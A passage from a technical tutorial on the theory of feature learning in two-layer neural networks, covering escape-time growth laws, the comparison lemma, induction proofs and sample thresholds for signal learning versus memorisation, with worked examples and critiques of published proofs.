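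Growth with q = 2 still separates features of different strength, because c then differs between features. Suppose the components along two features start at 10⁻⁴ and grow at rates proportional to 0.8 and 0.6. When the stronger one reaches 1, it has grown by a factor of 10⁴, while the weaker one has grown by a factor of (10⁴)^(0.6/0.8) = 1,000 and reached 0.1. This applies equally to every neuron, so they all turn towards the stronger feature and none drops out.

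Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove both halves of this contrast for two-layer networks that start from weights of size ε. If a unit's output is linear in its input weights, multiplying it by the output weight gives q = 2. When the strongest direction reaches constant size, the others are still of order ε^(1 − c_2/c_1), where c_1 and c_2 are the two largest growth rates. If the unit's output is quadratic in its input weights, multiplying it by the output weight gives q = 3, and one unit reaches constant size while all the others are still of order ε. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the separation between units persists for higher powers and may be stronger, and their simulation of the cubic case agrees.

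They also test the two mechanisms by changing the width and the data. Their quadratic example is linear self-attention, a simplified form of the layer that lets a language model relate different positions in a text. Its units are called attention heads. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in the loss. This is expected if the plateaus come from gaps between the starting values of different units, because the best few values lie closer together when more are drawn at random. Adding neurons to a linear network had almost no effect. Making all the data directions equally strong removed every plateau except the first from the linear network, but only shortened those of the attention network.

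The relevant power is the one that dominates the activation near zero. For small z, tanh(z) is nearly linear, so a tanh network starts out like a linear one, and all its neurons turn toward the same direction. The activation z · tanh(z) is nearly quadratic for small z, and Zhang and colleagues observed that a network with this activation learns one neuron at a time.

Ren and colleagues rely on a similar threshold. Because their h starts at degree 4 or above, they can show that the network learns different features almost independently. They leave degree 2 to separate work.

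### Two neurons on one feature

A reduced version of the running example shows how large the effect is. Take a single feature of strength a = 1 and two neurons, and let h be the fourth Hermite polynomial. Neuron 1 starts at s = 0.005 and neuron 2 at s = 0.004, which are typical values for good starts when d is about 500. Ignoring the factor 1 − s, the escape times are

1/(8 × 0.005) = 25 and 1/(8 × 0.004) = 31.25.

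At time 25, when the formula for neuron 1 diverges, neuron 2 has only reached 1/(250 − 200) = 0.02.

The factor 1 − s removes the divergence. Separating variables in ds/dt = 8s²(1 − s) gives

8t = [log(s/(1 − s)) − 1/s], evaluated from s_0 to s.

Neuron 1 reaches 0.9 at about t = 25.8, when neuron 2 is near 0.022. The table follows both neurons up to that time.

| Time | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1's share |
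|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0040 | 56% |
| 12.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0066 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 69% |
| 24 | 0.091 | 0.017 | 84% |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.019 | 93% |
| 25.8 | 0.90 | 0.022 | 98% |

The two neurons are hard to tell apart for the first half of the time, and they separate mostly in the last two units of time. With q = 2, neuron 1's share would stay at 56% as long as the growth law applied.

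A general formula for the competing neuron follows from the simpler law without the factor 1 − s. At the escape time of a leader that starts at s_1, a neuron that starts at s_2 has reached

s_1 s_2/(s_1 − s_2).

Neuron 2 has therefore grown by a factor of s_1/(s_1 − s_2), the reciprocal of the leader's relative lead. In the example, the lead is 20% of s_1, so neuron 2 grows fivefold. With a lead of 1%, it would grow a hundredfold, from about 0.005 to about 0.5, which is no longer small.

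This explains much of the dimension requirement in the theorem of Ren and colleagues. Their guaranteed lead for ten neurons and two features was about 0.013%, which allows a competing neuron to grow by a factor of about 7,700. Since squared overlaps start near 1/d, the competing neuron stays small in this rough estimate only if d is well above 7,700. The full proof needs a far larger d because it must also account for the error terms.

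With a higher information exponent, the same head start leaves neuron 2 further behind, but neuron 1 takes longer to escape. If h is the sixth Hermite polynomial, the escape time is 1/(24 s_0²), which is about 1,667 for neuron 1 and 2,604 for neuron 2. Neuron 1 takes about 67 times longer to escape than it does for degree 4, and when it escapes, neuron 2 has reached only 0.0067, compared with 0.02 for degree 4.

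These exact solutions exist for gradient flow but not for finite steps, so the induction argument uses a discrete comparison lemma instead.

### Direction first, then size

A neuron that points along a feature contributes nothing to the output until it also has a substantial norm. In the tied network, the squared length |w|² is the neuron's output weight. For a neuron that is still small, the gradient formulas of Ren and colleagues give

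d log |w|²/dt = 4a s².

The squared length |w|² grows in proportion to itself, but at a tiny rate while s is small. The relative growth rate of s is 8as, which is 2/s times that of |w|². At s = 0.005, this factor is 400.

Since d log(1 − s)/dt = −8a s², combining the two equations shows that |w|⁴(1 − s) stays constant while the network's output is negligible, so |w|² is proportional to 1/√(1 − s). When neuron 1 reaches s = 0.9, its squared length is only 3.2 times its starting value. Neuron 2's squared length, at s = 0.022, has grown by about 1%.

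Suppose that both squared lengths start at 10⁻⁸. At t = 25.8, neuron 1 is well aligned but contributes about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to an output that should reach 1. The loss has not visibly changed. From then on |w|² grows like e^(4t), and it reaches half of its final value at about t = 30.1. The growth then levels off, because the neuron's own output reduces the residual:

d log |w|²/dt = 4(a s² − |w|²).

With s = 1, the squared length settles at |w|² = a, the feature strength.

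Neuron 2 keeps turning towards the feature until neuron 1 has fitted it. Deflation then stops neuron 2 at an s of about 0.08. Its squared length ends about 4% above its starting value.

The outcome changes if the squared lengths start at 10⁻¹². Neuron 1 aligns at the same time as before but needs about 2.3 more units of time to grow, so it only reaches half size at t = 32.4. That is too late to stop neuron 2, which passes s = 0.9 at about t = 32.1 and ends above 0.99. Neuron 2's squared length ends at about 12 times its starting value, or roughly 10⁻¹¹. It therefore points almost exactly along the feature but contributes essentially nothing, and it counts as a competing neuron because it is so small.

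To prove that the competing neurons also keep small overlaps, one therefore needs the winner's growth in length to take less time than the gap between the two escape times. This is easy in high dimension, because the gap is proportional to d times the relative lead, while the growth in length takes time of order log(1/σ_0²)/a. With starts of 2.5/d and 2/d at d = 50,000, the gap would be 625 units of time, and the growth from 10⁻⁸ would take about 5.

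### ReLU networks separate direction and size less cleanly

In a plain ReLU network, a neuron starts growing before its direction has settled. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, studies two-layer ReLU classifiers and measures a neuron's size by A, the product of the lengths of its input and output weights. Before the loss drops, the growth rate of A is proportional to cos δ, where δ is the angle between the neuron's input weights and its current target direction. Pinson concludes that the ratio of two neurons' sizes grows exponentially during this period, at a rate proportional to the difference between their cosines, so even a slight advantage in alignment is amplified.

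That conclusion depends on treating the angles as constant, and they do not stay constant for long. If the pull on a neuron is a fixed vector γ and its two layers start balanced, the equations for the output weight and for the component of the input weights along γ are linear and have an exact solution. After a long time, A is proportional to

A_0 ((1 + cos δ_0)/2)² e^(2|γ|t),

where A_0 and δ_0 are the starting size and angle. A neuron that starts at a right angle to γ therefore ends up a quarter as large as one that starts perfectly aligned. In high dimension nearly all neurons start close to a right angle, so the ratios between them stay close to 1. This agrees with the earlier result of Tsikouras and colleagues that each neuron keeps a share of the output set by its starting weights.

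Larger differences can arise because a ReLU neuron responds to only some of the training examples. Neurons that respond to the same examples form a group with its own pull γ, and Pinson finds that these groups align at different speeds. Within a group, the neurons that align early reduce the error, which weakens the gradient for the rest.

Pinson trained a network of 250 neurons on 200 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, starting from small weights. The angles at step 500, before the loss dropped, predicted the neurons' final sizes very well, and the angles at the start were already informative. After training, merging all neurons with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. That is still far more neurons than the handful in the theorem of Ren and colleagues. With more conventional starting weights, the initial plateau disappeared and merging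 neurons did affect the loss.

### Competition inside a single neuron

The same growth law can also select among the features within one neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add two whole numbers and return the remainder after division by a prime p. The useful features in this task are waves of different frequencies over the p possible inputs. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies and ends with a single one.

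For each frequency in a neuron, let α be the magnitude of the wave in the input weights, β its magnitude in the output weights, and D the mismatch between their phases (the positions of the peaks). D is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase. With a quadratic activation and small weights,

dα/dt ≈ 2p αβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ p α² cos D.

Once the phases match, cos D = 1. If α = √2 β, which these equations preserve, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ², the growth law with q = 3. He and colleagues describe this as larger components growing faster. They prove that when all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude, the one with the smallest phase mismatch eventually dominates. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the starting magnitude, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the escape-time formula for q = 3.

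Here, too, the phases align before most of the weights' growth, because the equations conserve α²β sin D. If α and β start equal, β grows less than fourfold while sin D falls by a factor of 100.

The outcome for whole neurons is different. He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons for p = 23. The neurons kept nearly identical magnitudes and together covered all 11 available frequencies. So the network was not sparse in its neurons, even though each neuron was sparse in its frequencies. Part of the reason may be their optimiser, AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. This probably weakens the advantage of neurons with larger gradients, much as sign SGD does in the parity problem.

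## Writing the induction hypothesis and closing it

The growth law holds only while the competing neurons stay small, and the proof uses the growth law to show that they stay small. The proof therefore has to establish both facts together, one iteration at a time.

### The logic of the induction

The induction hypothesis is a list of bounds. At t = 0, proving them usually requires only Gaussian tail bounds on the random initialization. The inductive step assumes that the bounds hold at every iteration up to t. Substituting them into the gradient formula reduces it to a simple update for each neuron. Adding the updates from iterations 0 through t to the initial weights gives the weights at t + 1. The induction closes if these weights satisfy every bound on the list with the same constants.

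Many papers phrase the same argument as a contradiction. Suppose some bound fails, and let τ be the first iteration at which one does. All the bounds hold up to τ − 1, so the step argument shows that they also hold at τ, which is a contradiction. Under gradient flow there is no "next" iteration, but a continuous quantity must reach a bound before violating it. It is therefore enough to derive a stricter bound than the one assumed. For example, one assumes that a quantity is at most 2σ_0 and derives that it is at most 1.1σ_0.

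The constants must not get worse from one iteration to the next. If the bound Kσ_0 at iteration t yields only 1.01Kσ_0 at t + 1, then after 1,000 iterations the bound has grown by a factor of about 21,000 and is too loose to be useful. Order notation can hide this mistake. The same reasoning would prove that a single constant bounds every whole number, since 0 is O(1), and if t is O(1), then so is t + 1. To avoid the mistake, the proof should compare the weights at t + 1 with the starting weights and show that the total change since the start is small enough to keep the weights within the original bound.

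### A hypothesis for one feature

The simplest complete example has one feature v of strength 1 and the population loss. The target is y(x) = h_3(v · x), with h_3 the scaled Hermite polynomial of degree 3, and the network is

f(x) = Σ_j |w_j|³ h_3(w̄_j · x), where j runs from 1 to m.

Write u_j = w_j · v for the component of neuron j along the feature, and z_j for the rest of its weight vector, so that w_j = u_j v + z_j. The Hermite identity turns the loss into

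L = ½ − Σ_j u_j³ + ½ Σ_j Σ_l (w_j · w_l)³,

and a gradient step of size η becomes

u_j ← u_j + 3η [u_j² − Σ_l (w_j · w_l)² u_l],

z_j ← z_j − 3η Σ_l (w_j · w_l)² z_l.

The term 3ηu_j² is the growth law with q = 3. The sums over l contain the full effect of the network's output on neuron j.

Suppose every weight vector starts with length σ_0. Let neuron 1 have the largest starting component, x_0, which is at least σ_0/√d. Every other neuron starts with u_j ≤ (1 − δ)x_0, where the gap δ is neuron 1's relative lead and is at most ½. Set ε = δ/8, and let T be the first iteration at which u_1 reaches A = (ε/4)^(1/3). We say that neuron 1 escapes at T, and A is small enough that neuron 1 has not yet changed the residual much. The hypothesis covers the iterations before T.

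| Item | Bound at every iteration up to t | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Residual | The root-mean-square output of the network is at most ε | Keeps the loss near ½ |
| 2. Winner | Each step so far has raised u_1 by 3ηu_1², up to a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | Limits the time before escape |
| 3. Competitors | −2σ_0 ≤ u_j ≤ 2x_0/δ for every j ≥ 2 | Keeps the competitors' pull on the winner small |
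| 4. Irrelevant directions | The length of z_j is at most 2σ_0 for every j | Keeps the products w_j · w_l small |

Item 1 alone is too weak to support the others. An output of size ε can change the gradient of neuron j by an amount of order ε|w_j|², while the feature's pull on a typical neuron is only about 3|w_j|²/d at the start. Unless ε is far below 1/d, this change could exceed the pull. The proof therefore needs items 3 and 4, which bound each product w_j · w_l separately.

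Item 2 controls the winner's growth rate instead of its position. Under du/dt = 3u², a small change in the starting value u_0 has grown by a factor of (u/u_0)² when the component reaches u. If u rises from 10⁻⁴ to 0.1, that factor is a million. A useful bound of the form "u_1 is within 1% of the exact solution at time t" would therefore not hold until escape, whereas a 1% error in the rate shifts the escape time by only about 1%.

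### The comparison lemma

Proving item 3 requires a way to compare two sequences that follow the same kind of growth law at slightly different speeds. Let q be at least 3, and let x and y be positive sequences with

x(t+1) ≥ x(t) + ηC x(t)^(q−1) and y(t+1) ≤ y(t) + ηC′ y(t)^(q−1).

Suppose that their starting values satisfy

C′ y_0^(q−2) ≤ (1 − δ) C x_0^(q−2).

Then, when x first reaches a constant A, y is at most about y_0 δ^(−1/(q−2)).

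A sequence's escape time is inversely proportional to C x_0^(q−2), so the condition requires the winner to escape in at most a fraction 1 − δ of the time the competitor would need. The conclusion holds however small the starting values are. As x_0 and y_0 shrink together, x grows by an ever larger factor before it reaches A, while y still grows by at most the same fixed factor.

For continuous time the proof takes a few lines. Write n = q − 2. Since dx/dt ≥ Cx^(n+1), the quantity x^(−n) falls at a rate of at least nC. It stays positive, so x reaches A before time

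T = 1/(nC x_0^n).

In the same way, y^(−n) falls at a rate of at most nC′. At time T it is therefore still at least

y_0^(−n) − nC′T = y_0^(−n) [1 − C′ y_0^n/(C x_0^n)] ≥ δ y_0^(−n).

Taking the power −1/n of both sides gives y(T) ≤ y_0 δ^(−1/n).

In the two-neuron version of the running example, q = 3, C = C′ = 8 and δ = 0.2. The lemma therefore limits the competitor to fivefold growth, from 0.004 to 0.02, which matches the exact solution. In the three-neuron version, neurons 1 and 3 start with squared overlaps with v_1 of 2.5/d and 1.5/d, so δ = 0.4 and neuron 3 can grow by a factor of at most 2.5, to 3.75/d.

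Finite steps affect the two sequences differently. The function y^(−n) is convex, so its graph lies above its tangent lines, and a single step lowers it by at most nηC′. That is exactly the continuous rate, and the bound on y needs no correction. For x, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion reduces the guaranteed fall per step from nηC to nηC(1 − β), where

β = (q − 1)ηC A^(q−2)/2.

The winner may therefore take longer by a factor of up to 1/(1 − β). Provided that β is below δ and at most ½, the conclusion becomes

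y(T) ≤ y_0 (δ − β)^(−1/(q−2)).

For the two-neuron example with η = 0.01 and A = 0.5, β is 0.04 and the ceiling rises from 0.02 to 0.025. The competitor's true value stays just below 0.02. The formula for β uses the worst-case error at every step, but during most steps x is tiny and the error is negligible.

Researchers often call this result the tensor power method lemma, after an algorithm that finds hidden directions in a multi-dimensional array of numbers by repeatedly applying an update of the same power form. Allen-Zhu and Li prove their version, Lemma C.19 of the ensemble paper, by splitting the range of x into stages in which x grows by a fixed factor slightly above 1. They bound the time spent in each stage and sum the bounds as a geometric series. Their error term requires η to be smaller than x_0 divided by logarithmic factors, a condition the convexity argument doesn't need. Their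 version also allows C to change between iterations. If both sequences share the same changing factor, one can measure time by the running total of that factor, and the comparison still holds.

### Proving each item at the next iteration

Four conditions on the sizes are enough to close the induction for the one-feature model:

- m ≤ d,
- m d σ_0³ ≤ ε/1000,
- η ≤ δ/6,
- x_0 ≤ δσ_0/2.

The last condition holds when d is large, because x_0 is only of order σ_0 √(log m)/√d. This condition keeps the upper bound 2x_0/δ in item 3 below σ_0. We now assume that all four items hold up to iteration t and that u_1 is still below A.

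**The winner.** In the update for u_1, the sum over l is the amount by which the network's output weakens the feature's pull. We compare each term with u_1². The winner's own term is |w_1|⁴ u_1, which items 2 and 4 bound by (2A³ + 32√d σ_0³) u_1². By items 3 and 4, each competitor adds at most 80dσ_0³ u_1². The factor d appears because u_1 may be as small as σ_0/√d while the irrelevant parts z_j have lengths of order σ_0. Since 2A³ = ε/2, the total is at most

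(ε/2 + 112 m d σ_0³) u_1² ≤ ε u_1².

The next step therefore follows the growth law up to a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which is item 2 of the induction hypothesis at t + 1.

**The competitors' ceiling.** In the update for a competitor, every term with a positive u_l is subtracted. The winner's output can only slow the competitors down. Only neurons with a negative component can help a competitor, and items 3 and 4 limit their combined help to 162mσ_0⁵. By the second condition, this is less than ε times the square of (1 − δ)x_0. So if y starts at (1 − δ)x_0 and follows

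y(t+1) = y(t) + 3η(1 + ε) y(t)²,

then no competitor ever exceeds y. One sequence bounds all m − 1 competitors at once.

We apply the comparison lemma with C = 3(1 − ε) for the winner and C′ = 3(1 + ε) for y. The errors in the two rates reduce the gap from δ to about 0.73δ, and the finite steps reduce it by at most another 0.125δ. The gap is still at least 0.6δ, so y stays below 1.7x_0/δ, within the ceiling of 2x_0/δ. The lemma uses the winner's growth only at iterations 0 to t, which is already known.

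**The floor and the irrelevant directions.** Every weight vector starts with length σ_0 and these bounds allow 2σ_0, so we have to show that the total drift before escape is smaller than σ_0. The winner's growth law limits 3ηt to at most about 1.14√d/σ_0 in that period. Interactions among small neurons move z_j by at most order mσ_0⁵ per unit of time, which adds up to at most order m√d σ_0⁴ over the whole period. The second condition makes this much smaller than σ_0.

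The winner's effect on the others is larger, because it contains a term proportional to σ_0³u_1², and u_1 is no longer small near escape. By item 2, each step raises u_1 by at least 3η(1 − ε)u_1², so the sum of 3ηu_1² over all iterations is at most A/(1 − ε). The winner's total effect on another neuron's irrelevant part is therefore of order σ_0³, a better bound than multiplying the term's largest value by the available time would give. The m competitors together change z_1 by at most order mσ_0³, which is still small. The same kind of calculation proves the lower bound −2σ_0, and every total is below a tenth of σ_0.

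The root-mean-square output is at most Σ_j |w_j|³. The winner contributes less than 0.4ε to this sum before escape, and the competitors contribute at most 27mσ_0³, which is far smaller. This proves item 1, the claim about the residual, and completes the induction.

For example, suppose there are m = 1,000 neurons and the gap is δ = 0.01. The largest of the 1,000 starting components is typically about 3.2σ_0/√d, so the fourth condition requires d to be at least about 410,000. The second condition then allows σ_0 = 10⁻⁵. The winner starts at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and grows more than a millionfold to reach A, about 0.07, while no competitor exceeds 200x_0.

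The only randomness in this proof is in the starting weights. The probability of success is therefore the probability that the best neuron starts with a lead of at least δ, and the rest of the argument is deterministic. With a fixed training set, the induction hypothesis also needs conditions on memorised noise. Online training instead adds random fluctuations at every step. In both cases, we also have to ask how many examples the proof needs.

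### Sets of neurons that can still win

Near ties are common in wide networks, so the convenient assumption of a single winner with a guaranteed lead can fail. Among 1,000 neurons, the best starting component has about a one in ten chance of leading the second best by less than 1%. When a proof covers many features at once, such ties will occur for some of them. The proof can avoid having to resolve these ties by putting all the neurons close to the lead into a set at the start. Every neuron outside the set then trails the leader by a known margin, whatever happens among the neurons inside it.

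In the ensemble paper, Allen-Zhu and Li give each of the k classes two features and its own group of m neurons. For class i, the set M_i^(0) contains every neuron whose starting inner product with at least one of the two features is within a relative distance O(1/log k) of the largest in the group. With high probability, this set has at most O(log⁵ k) neurons. It depends only on the starting weights, so it stays fixed throughout the proof.

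Their Induction Hypothesis B.3 has nine items. The last three closely match the one-feature list. The largest inner product in each group stays between order σ_0 and a power of log k; up to logarithmic factors, no inner product between a neuron and its class's features falls below −σ_0, and no neuron outside M_i^(0) has an inner product with those features above σ_0. The other six describe how neurons respond to individual image patches. They ensure that the response to a patch containing a feature is close to what the inner product with that feature predicts, and treat separately the training examples that show only one of their class's two features.

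Lemma C.24 proves the bound on neurons outside the set. It assumes Hypothesis B.3 at all iterations before t and derives the bound at t, in three stages. The first stage lasts until the leading neuron of the class has grown to nearly constant size, and the comparison lemma applies throughout it. The leading neuron and a competitor outside the set follow the same feature at the same rate, and the definition of the set gives a gap of order 1/log k between them. For the paper's main case, q = 4, the form of the lemma given above then implies that the competitor grows by a factor of at most about √(log k).

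In the later stages, the neurons outside the set are on the flat part of the smoothed ReLU, where its slope is at most of order σ_0^(q−1). The proof also shows that after the second stage, the average error on ordinary training examples, summed over all later iterations, is at most k/η up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying the step size, the slope and this sum gives a further growth of at most kσ_0^(q−1). Since Allen-Zhu and Li choose σ_0^(q−2) = 1/k, this growth is at most σ_0, so the bound keeps the same order until the end of training. The printed proof of C.24 is only a sketch. It refers to the proof of Lemma C.23, which treats competition between the two features of a class, and leaves the details of the first stage to the reader.

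Lemma C.23 uses a second set, which also depends only on the starting weights and the training data. A feature belongs to this set if its largest starting inner product, corrected for how strongly the feature appears in the data, exceeds that of the other feature in the same class by a relative margin of 1/log² m. At most one feature per class can qualify, and for nearly every class one does. The proof shows that the other feature then stays unlearned. Even the weaker feature of a class qualifies with probability at least m^(−O(1)), which explains why independently trained networks learn different features.

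*Feature Purification* classifies neurons by its two fixed thresholds rather than by their distance from the leader. Allen-Zhu and Li call a neuron a "potential" winner for a feature if its squared inner product with the feature starts above the lower threshold, 2.01σ_0² log d. The "sure" winners are the neurons described earlier as certain to learn a feature.

The Gaussian tail formula makes it plausible that each feature has at most d^0.01 potential winners. A neuron passes the lower threshold for a given feature with probability about d^(−1.005), so a network of d^1.01 neurons has about d^0.005 potential winners per feature, ignoring logarithmic factors. These statements are about the limit of large d. At d = 10,000, d^0.01 is 1.1, and it doesn't reach 2 until d is about 10³⁰.

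A neuron that is a potential winner but not a sure one may learn the feature, another feature, or neither. The proof does not determine which, and requires only that there be few such neurons. For the sure winners, one theorem shows that the leading inner product grows faster than the others until it is much larger, and a second shows that it stays much larger for the rest of training.

A proof can also follow the distribution of neurons instead of each neuron. Li, Ma and Zhang did this in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (July 2020), five months before the ensemble paper. Their target is a weighted sum of |v_i · x| over d perpendicular features v_i, and their network consists of ReLU neurons with output weights tied to the lengths of their input weights. They first analyse an infinitely wide network, represented by a probability distribution over weight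 vectors. The symmetry of the inputs and the target simplifies the motion of this distribution. They then treat the m neurons of the actual network as a random sample from it.

The absolute value function has a Hermite term of degree 2, and Li and colleagues show that training fits the terms in order of degree. The distribution first fits the terms of degrees 0 and 2. After a long plateau, growth speeds up and the distribution fits the terms of degree 4 and above, which determine the individual features. They compare this second phase to the tensor power method.

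When the proof treats the neurons as a sample, the difference between the sampled gradient and the ideal one shrinks only like 1/√m + 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The bound also depends on the largest possible weight, so the algorithm stops updating any neuron whose length passes a threshold. The theorem needs a width polynomial in d, and the degrees of some of its polynomials may depend on κ, a constant that limits how unequal the feature strengths can be. Ren and colleagues describe the resulting complexity as exponential in the ratio of the largest to the smallest strength. Their own theorem, which matches neurons to features one by one, avoids this dependence.

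### Common errors, and how to spot them

**Circular use of a bound.** The proof of a bound at iteration t + 1 may use any bound up to iteration t. It may also use other bounds at t + 1 if they are proved first, without relying on the bound in question. Circularity usually enters when the inductive step cites a lemma that assumes the hypothesis "for all iterations", though such a citation can be valid. In the ensemble paper, for example, Claim C.11 assumes the hypothesis at every iteration, and the lemmas that close the induction use the claim while assuming the hypothesis only before t. This is harmless because the claim's conclusion about an iteration depends only on earlier ones, but the reader has to check that. A safe method is to list, for each statement, which statements its proof uses and at which iterations. The proof is circular if following these references leads from a statement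 back to itself at the same iteration.

A proof can go wrong by applying a union bound to incorrect probabilities. A union bound limits the chance that any of several events occurs by adding up their probabilities, and it is valid even if the events depend on one another. For a fixed weight vector w and a random noise vector ξ of length about 1, the inner product w · ξ typically has size about |w|/√d. After a gradient step on the example that contains ξ, however, w includes a multiple of ξ, and the inner product can be much larger. A sign of the mistake is the claim that w(t) · ξ is small with high probability for each t, "and a union bound over t completes the proof", when ξ was part of the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid the problem by using randomness only in facts about the starting weights and the data, such as the fact that different noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. The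 induction over iterations is then deterministic.

The comparison lemma needs a positive gap after all errors in the rates have been subtracted. If each neuron's rate has an error of ε, the gap shrinks by about 2ε. A 1% lead is therefore not enough when the rate error is also 1%, however small the starting weights are. This is hard to see when a paper writes both quantities as 1/polylog(k), meaning one over some unspecified power of log k, because the argument works only if the error has the higher power in its denominator. The ensemble paper first defines the set of winning features with a relative margin of 1/log² m, but restates the definition before Lemma C.23 with an additive margin of 1/polylog(k). That is far larger than the starting inner products, so only the relative margin makes sense there. Ren and colleagues state the powers explicitly. The eighth power in their condition on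 the dimension applies to 1/Δ, where Δ measures the guaranteed lead.

**Constants can grow with the number of iterations.** The numerical example above takes about 4 billion steps to escape at the largest step size its conditions allow. A bound that loosened by one part in a hundred million at each step would end up more than 10¹⁷ times weaker. This error can come from writing O(·) on both sides of an inductive step without fixing the constant. It can also come from bounding the distance between two training runs by a general stability estimate with constant L, which gives a factor e^(Lt). Such a factor is acceptable over a time of order 1/L, but escape takes far longer.

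Even if each competitor is of order σ_0, the sum over all m neurons can be as large as mσ_0, which may not be negligible. The ensemble paper states Theorem C.2 twice, with different limits on the width m. The limit is about 1/(sσ_0^q) in the first version, where s is the typical number of irrelevant features in an input, and only 1/σ_0 in the second. In the paper's main example, with q = 4 and σ_0 = 1/√k, these limits are k²/s and √k. Two steps of the proof add up the competitors' inner products and treat the sum as small, which requires the stricter limit. The wider range can probably be recovered, but the proof would have to bound the sum of the neurons' outputs instead. The smoothed ReLU turns an inner product of σ_0 into an output of order σ_0^q, and the sum of m such outputs does remain small.

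## How many samples a fixed training set needs

The induction in the previous section used the population loss, but training in practice often reuses a fixed set of n examples. The same noise then enters the gradient at every pass, and a neuron can lower the training loss by growing along that noise instead of along the feature. The proof has to compare the two growth rates and show which is faster.

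### The signal-noise decomposition

Cao and colleagues do this in the patch model, where example i consists of a signal patch y_i μ and a noise patch ξ_i. The noise has standard deviation σ_p per coordinate, so its length is close to σ_p √d. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = |μ|/(σ_p √d). The network has m neurons with output weight 1/m and m with −1/m. Its activation is max(0, z)^q with q > 2, and its loss is the cross-entropy log(1 + e^(−y f(x))).

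Since training changes a weight vector only along μ and the training noise vectors, a neuron whose output weight has sign b = ±1 has, at iteration t, the weights

w(t) = w(0) + b γ(t) μ/|μ|² + Σ_i ρ_i(t) ξ_i/|ξ_i|².

The signal coefficient γ measures how much the neuron has learned of the feature, and the noise coefficient ρ_i measures how far it has memorised example i. All the coefficients start at zero. Write g_i = 1/(1 + e^(y_i f(x_i))) for the size of the loss derivative on example i, which is close to ½ at the start and tends to zero as the network fits the example. The gradient step then becomes

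γ ← γ + (η/nm) |μ|² Σ_i g_i σ′(w · y_i μ),

ρ_i ← ρ_i + b y_i (η/nm) |ξ_i|² g_i σ′(w · ξ_i).

All n examples can contribute to γ, but only example i contributes to ρ_i.

Since g_i and σ′ are never negative, γ can only increase. For the same reason, ρ_i only increases if the example's label matches the sign b, and only decreases otherwise. The inner product w · ξ_i has no such property. Because the noise vectors are not exactly perpendicular, it equals

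w(0) · ξ_i + ρ_i + Σ_k ρ_k (ξ_k · ξ_i)/|ξ_k|², where k runs over the other examples,

and the terms in the last sum can have either sign.

With monotone coefficients, a bound on the size of a coefficient at the end of a period covers every earlier iteration, and a signal coefficient that has reached 2 stays at 2 or above. The cross terms then need only one estimate. Each factor (ξ_k · ξ_i)/|ξ_k|² is of order 1/√d, and Cao and colleagues show by a separate induction that no coefficient exceeds 4 log T*, where T* is the longest training time they allow. The sum is therefore at most of order n/√d, up to logarithms. The cap holds because an example with a large noise coefficient is already fitted, so its g_i is exponentially small. (The printed proof of the cap loses the factor 1/m in the network's output. In wide networks the cap should grow like (m log T*)^(1/q) instead.)

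### Comparing two times

While the network's output is small, every g_i is close to ½, and both inner products follow the growth law. Let u = w · μ for a neuron with b = +1 and u > 0. About half of the examples have y_i = +1 and activate the neuron through their signal patch, so each step raises u by

η q |μ|² u^(q−1)/(4m).

For a matching example i, let v = w · ξ_i. Ignoring the cross terms, each step raises v by

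η q σ_p² d v^(q−1)/(2nm).

The typical starting values are σ_0 |μ| for u and σ_0 σ_p √d for v. Inserting them into the escape-time formula gives, up to a constant factor,

- signal learning: m σ_0^(2−q) |μ|^(−q)/η,
- memorisation: n m σ_0^(2−q) (σ_p √d)^(−q)/η.

The second time divided by the first is n · SNR^q, up to a constant factor (one half with the constants above). The learning rate, the number of neurons and the initialisation scale all cancel. The factor n appears because all the examples share one signal, while each noise vector appears in only one example. Of the q factors of SNR, two come from the squared lengths in the update equations and the other q − 2 from the starting values, so a higher power of the ReLU increases the advantage of the longer patch.

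For q = 3 and SNR = 0.1, the two times are equal at n near 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. At SNR = 0.05, they are equal at n near 8,000. Halving the SNR multiplies the required number of examples by 2^q. For q = 4, the required numbers at these two SNRs would be 10,000 and 160,000.

The comparison lemma gives the same threshold. Its condition on the two starting values and rates becomes 1/(n · SNR^q) ≤ 1 − δ, and the slower quantity then grows by at most a factor of δ^(−1/(q−2)). If q = 3 and n is twice the threshold, δ is ½, so the noise inner products at most double while the signal escapes.

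### What happens on each side

Cao and colleagues prove one theorem for each side of the threshold. The first assumes that n · SNR^q exceeds a power of logarithms. With probability at least 1 − 1/d, at least one neuron of each output sign reaches a signal coefficient of constant size, while every noise coefficient stays at or below the order of the starting inner products, σ_0 σ_p √d. The training loss falls below any chosen ε, and the test loss is at most 6ε + e^(−n²).

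The second theorem covers the case where n · SNR^q is below one over a power of logarithms. For every training example, some neuron acquires a noise coefficient of constant size, while no signal coefficient grows beyond the order σ_0 |μ|, up to logarithms. Once the network has fitted every example through its noise, the g_i are small, leaving little gradient for learning the signal. The training loss still falls below ε, as in the first case, but the test loss stays at a constant level, so the training loss alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

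Overfitting is called benign when a network fits its training set completely and still predicts well, and harmful when it then predicts badly. In the first theorem, though, the network memorises almost nothing. It fits the training set because the labels contain no errors and the signal is enough to predict them.

### Holding the noise coefficients down

The induction for the first theorem tracks Ψ(t), the largest |ρ_i| over all neurons and examples. The typical starting inner product with a noise vector is s_0 = σ_0 σ_p √d. Let Λ = log(8mn/δ), where δ is now the allowed failure probability. In the first stage, which lasts until the signal coefficients reach 2, the induction hypothesis is Ψ(t) ≤ s_0/2.

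If it holds at iteration t, no inner product with a training noise vector exceeds 4√Λ s_0. One step therefore raises Ψ by at most

(ηq/nm) (4√Λ s_0)^(q−1) · 2σ_p² d.

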